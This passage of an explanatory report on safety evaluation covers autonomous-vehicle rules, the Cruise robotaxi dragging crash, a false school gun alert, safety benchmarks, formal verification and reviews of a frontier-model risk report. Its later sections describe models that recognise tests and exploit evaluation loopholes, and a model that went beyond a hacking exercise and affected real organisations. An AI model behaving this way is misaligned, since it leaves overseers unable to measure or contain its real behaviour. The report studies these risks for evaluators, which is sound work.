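The draft contains no numerical limits, only general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the adopted standard as safety at least equal to a competent human driver's.

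Who checks this evidence depends on the country. The forum put identical rules into two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a government authority assesses the vehicle before sale and can demand demonstrations or further tests. Other members then accept its approval, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One lenient authority could therefore affect many countries. An official told the AFP news agency, CTV News' source, that the rules should take effect in January 2027. Connected Automated Driving gave summer 2026, but January 2027 fits the treaty's usual six-month wait.

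The United States belongs only to the 1998 treaty, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member decides through its own process what to adopt. Adoption would be awkward because, as Sidley points out, US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case leaves much to judgement.

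### What the Cruise robotaxi did after it stopped

On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her.

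| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but it doesn't consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, and braking immediately would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends a braking command |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her, but records a side impact |
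| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early because it detected a slipping wheel, not because it recognised a person, and it might otherwise have gone up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

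Investigators found no hardware or software failure. The software had pulled over as designed, but based on an incorrect assessment of what had happened. The investigators concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. A safety argument that covered only malfunctions would therefore have left out this danger.

In the small safety case above, sub-claim 6 would have had to cover how a car behaves after hitting a pedestrian. An overall crash rate couldn't support that claim, because this behaviour matters only after those rare collisions. Even if Waymo's cars had behaved correctly after all seven of their crashes that injured pedestrians, this would show with 95% confidence only that they behave incorrectly after less than about 35% of such crashes.

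Engineering review and deliberate tests are much better suited to the claim. A reviewer could have asked what the car would do if someone were underneath it, and engineers could have tested this with a dummy. They could also have required the car to stay still after any collision until a person released it. The Cruise car registered a collision but misclassified it, so this rule would very probably have prevented the dragging. The rule is also simple enough that engineers could prove the software follows it.

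A car that stays stopped can block traffic or an ambulance. Cruise had attracted heavy criticism for cars that did this, and Koopman suggests that it may have influenced the design. Improving one part of a safety case can weaken another, so reviewers need to reconsider the whole argument after a change.

The regulators' monitoring depended on Cruise telling them what had happened in the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time the company was talking to regulators and the media, but its first two written reports to NHTSA left it out. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November.

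### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The main objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. A team whose job is to argue that a car is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers. Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

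One reply is for a company to assign engineers to look for defeaters in the argument, and to judge their work by the flaws they find. These engineers would have to take unlikely situations seriously. After the San Francisco crash, some Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an event as an "insane hypothetical", though one had just happened.

Another is to have a safety case written by people who did not do the work it describes. Favarò and colleagues report that safety experts who did not develop or run Waymo's release methods wrote its safety case, and that another internal reviewer checked it for bias. This should help with honest mistakes, but it does less about commercial pressure, since everyone involved works for a company that wants to release the car.

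Outside assessors have less reason to want a particular answer, but they can fail too. The independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case approved it without proper scrutiny. An assessor who reads only the company's document sees only what the company chose to include. Assessors should therefore have access to the underlying data and run some tests of their own, as the UN rules allow authorities to demand.

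### Sub-claims that fail together

A safety case can look stronger than it is when several pieces of evidence share a weakness. Suppose that simulation and track testing would each miss a dangerous fault 1% of the time. If their misses were independent, both would miss it once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each method's misses occur because both methods rely on the same incomplete list of situations, both will miss it at least once in 200 cases, or 50 times as often.

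Companies can reduce this problem by drawing evidence from different sources, for instance by having outsiders write some of the test scenarios. They can also trace each assumption through the argument to see which sub-claims would fail if it were false. Neither method will reveal an assumption that nobody has noticed, which is why the UN rules and UL 4600 require monitoring after release.

Monitoring works best with a gradual release, which limits the harm from a hidden fault but makes the fault harder to detect. Suppose new software has a fault that causes one extra injury crash per million miles. In a first stage of 200,000 miles, it would cause 0.2 extra crashes on average, compared with about eight if a fleet of Waymo's size in spring 2026 ran it for two weeks. But the first stage would have only an 18% chance of producing even one such crash, so the company would probably see nothing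 wrong. It would learn more from near misses, which are far more common, if it has checked that they rise when crashes do.

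## When the stakes are misjudged or the use is not known in advance

Matching a method to the stakes only works if evaluators know what people will do with a system's output. If they get this wrong, a false alarm that should have taken a guard a minute to check can end with police pointing guns at a teenager. Developers of general-purpose models have a harder problem, because their users choose most of the applications after release.

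### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Gun Detect, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, is an image classifier that searches security-camera footage for guns. Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland introduced it in 2023 and connected it to more than 7,000 cameras. On 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert's staff looked at the image, thought it showed a gun and forwarded it to the school system. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the rest of the timeline.

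| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and searched him, but found no weapon. In November 2026 he and three friends sued Omnilert, the county and its school board, alleging that officers held all four at gunpoint.

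The principal was supposed to receive alerts for information only. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that this alert went to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, enlarged the image and did not notice the cancellation until after speaking to the police. The inspector general concluded that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation.

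Omnilert attributed the alert to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, while the inspector general pointed to the position and angle of his hand. The lawsuit also alleges that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false. *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the inspector general's finding was narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded over two years required notifying the police, but some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

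### What this use required

The school system could have learned little from a score on a benchmark of gun photos about how many false alerts to expect. Suppose the software checks one image a second from each of 7,000 cameras, for ten hours on each of 180 school days. That is about 45 billion images a year, so even an error rate of one in a billion would produce about 45 false alerts. Visible guns are so rare in schools that most alerts will be false even if the network is extremely accurate.

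The school system therefore needed to know how often a false alert would bring armed police:

armed responses per year = false alerts per year × share of false alerts that lead to an armed response.

The inspector general counted thousands of alerts. If 3,000 false alerts over two years led to one armed response, the 95% upper bound on the share of false alerts that lead to one is 4.7/3,000, or a little over two armed responses a year. There may also have been more than one armed response. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267* describes another alert in the same county, at Parkville High School, after which police searched the school and found no weapon.

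Staff could have exposed the problem with simple drills in which they sent a test alert, canceled it two minutes later and checked whether anyone still tried to call the police. If one recipient in five overlooked cancellations, 14 independent trials would have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one missed cancellation. The inspector general couldn't confirm that staff had received the training the school system described, because nobody supplied attendance logs.

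Evaluators would also need to test for missed guns, using replicas at different distances and in different light. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but didn't detect the gunman's handgun. No court has established that claim. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 5% of visible guns, evaluators would need about 60 staged trials without a miss. With a stricter alert threshold, the software would raise fewer false alarms but probably miss more guns.

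Changing who receives the alerts may help with false alarms more than a better network would. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team, The Baltimore Banner reports. A principal there could not act on an alert before the team had reviewed it.

### Signs that a system needs regrading

Some changes, such as a new kind of user, should make a developer or buyer reconsider the stakes even if the network stays the same. Suppose a landlord runs the pet app's classifier on photos of 5,000 pet-free flats to find tenants who keep dogs in breach of their leases. If it wrongly reports a dog in 1% of the flats, 50 tenants could face eviction over a mistake that cost a cent in the pet app.

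Letting a system's output trigger an action automatically can also raise the stakes. If every alert that Omnilert forwarded to Baltimore County had gone straight to a police dispatcher, more than 99% of the resulting call-outs would have been unnecessary.

Removing human review has a similar effect. Omnilert's monitoring passed on 4% of flagged objects, so without it the schools would have received 25 times as many alerts. Review can also weaken while it is still formally in place, because a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may stop looking carefully.

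Finally, a system may be used in many more places than it was tested in. Suppose a fault causes one armed response per 200 school-years. A one-year trial in five schools would have about a 2.5% chance of exposing the fault, but across Baltimore County's 165 schools it would cause an armed response almost once a year.

A developer can record the use that an evaluation covered and list the changes that require a new evaluation. That requirement is harder to enforce when customers make the changes. The pet app's developer might never hear about the landlord, although 5,000 photos of living rooms from one account would be a clue.

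### One model for pet photos and medicines

The same general-purpose model can caption a photo of a cat and tell a parent how much paracetamol to give a child, so its developer can't assign it a single level of stakes.

Testing a model on typical questions would mostly measure the harmless uses. Suppose people ask the model a billion questions a week, and one in 10,000 is about the dose of a medicine. If 1% of the answers to those questions were dangerous, 1,000 people a week would receive dangerous advice. Yet a benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn at random from real use would have less than a 10% chance of including any question about a dose.

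A company that builds a medicine adviser on top of the model knows how the adviser will be used and can run a trial with real patients, as IDx-DR's maker did. But many people will ask the general chatbot about medicines instead. The model's developer therefore has to test both the common uses and the most dangerous ones that its safeguards leave open.

Pre-release tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The tests could therefore miss dangerous capabilities.

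This undermines the usual statistics. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If r is the share of tests it recognises and p is its failure rate in real use, then

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × p.

If the model recognises 90% of tests, its real failure rate is ten times the measured one. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally put the rate below 1 in 1,000, but here they only put it below 1 in 100. Nobody knows precisely what share of tests the model recognises, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't reduce that share.

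More realistic tests would help, but they can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests. Evaluators who do allow it need to judge the stakes of the test as well as the stakes of the product.

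### What safety benchmarks can support

Developers also use safety benchmarks, which measure how often a model does something harmful in a fixed set of situations. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 that test AI agents. Most place the agent in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the real world. Many measure safety without checking whether the agent is still useful, so an agent that refused every request could do well on some of them.

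Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree. W was 0.10, and four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so the rankings showed no sign of agreement on which models were safer. The benchmarks measure different things, so this doesn't make any of them wrong. A model may be good at refusing a criminal's request but easily misled by instructions hidden in an email. A buyer therefore shouldn't treat a high score on one benchmark as a sign of general safety.

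*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a wider review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that few account for how bad a failure would be. Most (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

They suggest adjusting the scores for how often each kind of request occurs:

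estimated rate of unsafe answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of this kind.

In their example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Given how common such requests were in a collection of real conversations, the model would give about 1.1 unsafe answers to self-harm requests and about 6.9 to hateful ones per 100,000 queries. If an unsafe answer about self-harm did ten times as much damage as a hateful one, self-harm would be the larger problem, at 11 units of harm to 6.9. Refusal rates don't measure how often each kind of request occurs or how much harm an unsafe answer does.

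The adjustment also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as benchmark ones. People who want a harmful answer may rephrase a request until they get it, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A good benchmark score therefore can't establish that a model is safe to release for a high-stakes use.

A bad score can still be enough to stop a release. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, given tools, completed about half of the harmful tasks without anyone trying to trick it. This result shows that the model needed better safeguards before it could act for strangers, however common or rare such requests are. Safety benchmarks are also quick to rerun on each new version, so they make sense as a first screen before slower tests by experts.

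### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and Seshia, proposed formal verification for the most dangerous uses of AI, in a framework called guaranteed safe AI. Engineers would describe mathematically how a system's actions affect the world (the world model) and which effects are acceptable (the specification). A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification in that model.

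Suppose an AI system plans which power stations to run. The world model would contain the equations of the electricity grid and a range of possible faults, and the specification might limit the probability of a blackout. The AI would submit each plan with a proof, and a gatekeeper would block any plan whose proof failed, much like the monitor in Certified Control.

The main objection is that the world model and the specification are the hard part. Engineers have good equations for electricity grids, but a world model for a chatbot that advises on medicines would have to cover the patient's body, anything the patient forgot to mention and what the patient does with the advice. "Do no harm" isn't a usable specification, since the best treatment may have serious side effects.

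Any doubt about the world model limits the guarantee:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong).

If a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million when the world model is correct, but engineers are only 99% sure that the model is correct, they can guarantee only that the overall probability of harm is below about 1%. Proving a lower limit would hardly change that figure.

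In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of a British research programme's aims, Ammann accepts that trust would come to depend on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, wants tools that help people examine these by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. World models can also represent uncertainty, and a specification can be modest, for instance by limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. During operation, a monitor could check whether observations still fit the world model, with a backup controller ready to take over.

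These are good answers for a power grid, where instruments can reveal a mismatch quickly and engineers can prepare a safe fallback. They are weaker for medical advice, because a monitor can't detect an effect that nobody measures.

The programme belongs to ARIA, a British government research agency, and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers of this kind. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it dropped plans to fund specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

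The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and one of Dalrymple's ideas was a formally verified firewall. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some left for applications. Cybersecurity is urgent, and its world model is unusually manageable because people can describe a processor much more exactly than a patient. Success there would be only weak evidence that anyone can model the situations in which people use a chatbot.

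### METR's review of a low-risk claim

Without such proofs, developers of the most capable models have to argue from tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Much like a safety case, it divides the argument into claims, for instance that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, whereas it had assessed the risk for summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible".

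A clean test result is more reassuring when the tests are more likely to catch a misaligned model. Suppose there is a 10% chance before testing that a model is severely misaligned, and that a well-aligned model always passes. If the tests would catch 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 1%. If they would catch only 30%, a pass lowers it to about 7%. Nobody can measure this detection rate directly for models that successfully hide their aims. Anthropic lists as one of the argument's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

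In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they found the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

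The two judgements are compatible, because a risk can be low even when the argument that it is low is poor. Better access may help reviewers test such arguments. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

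In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk from misalignment was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, even if their test results look just as good.
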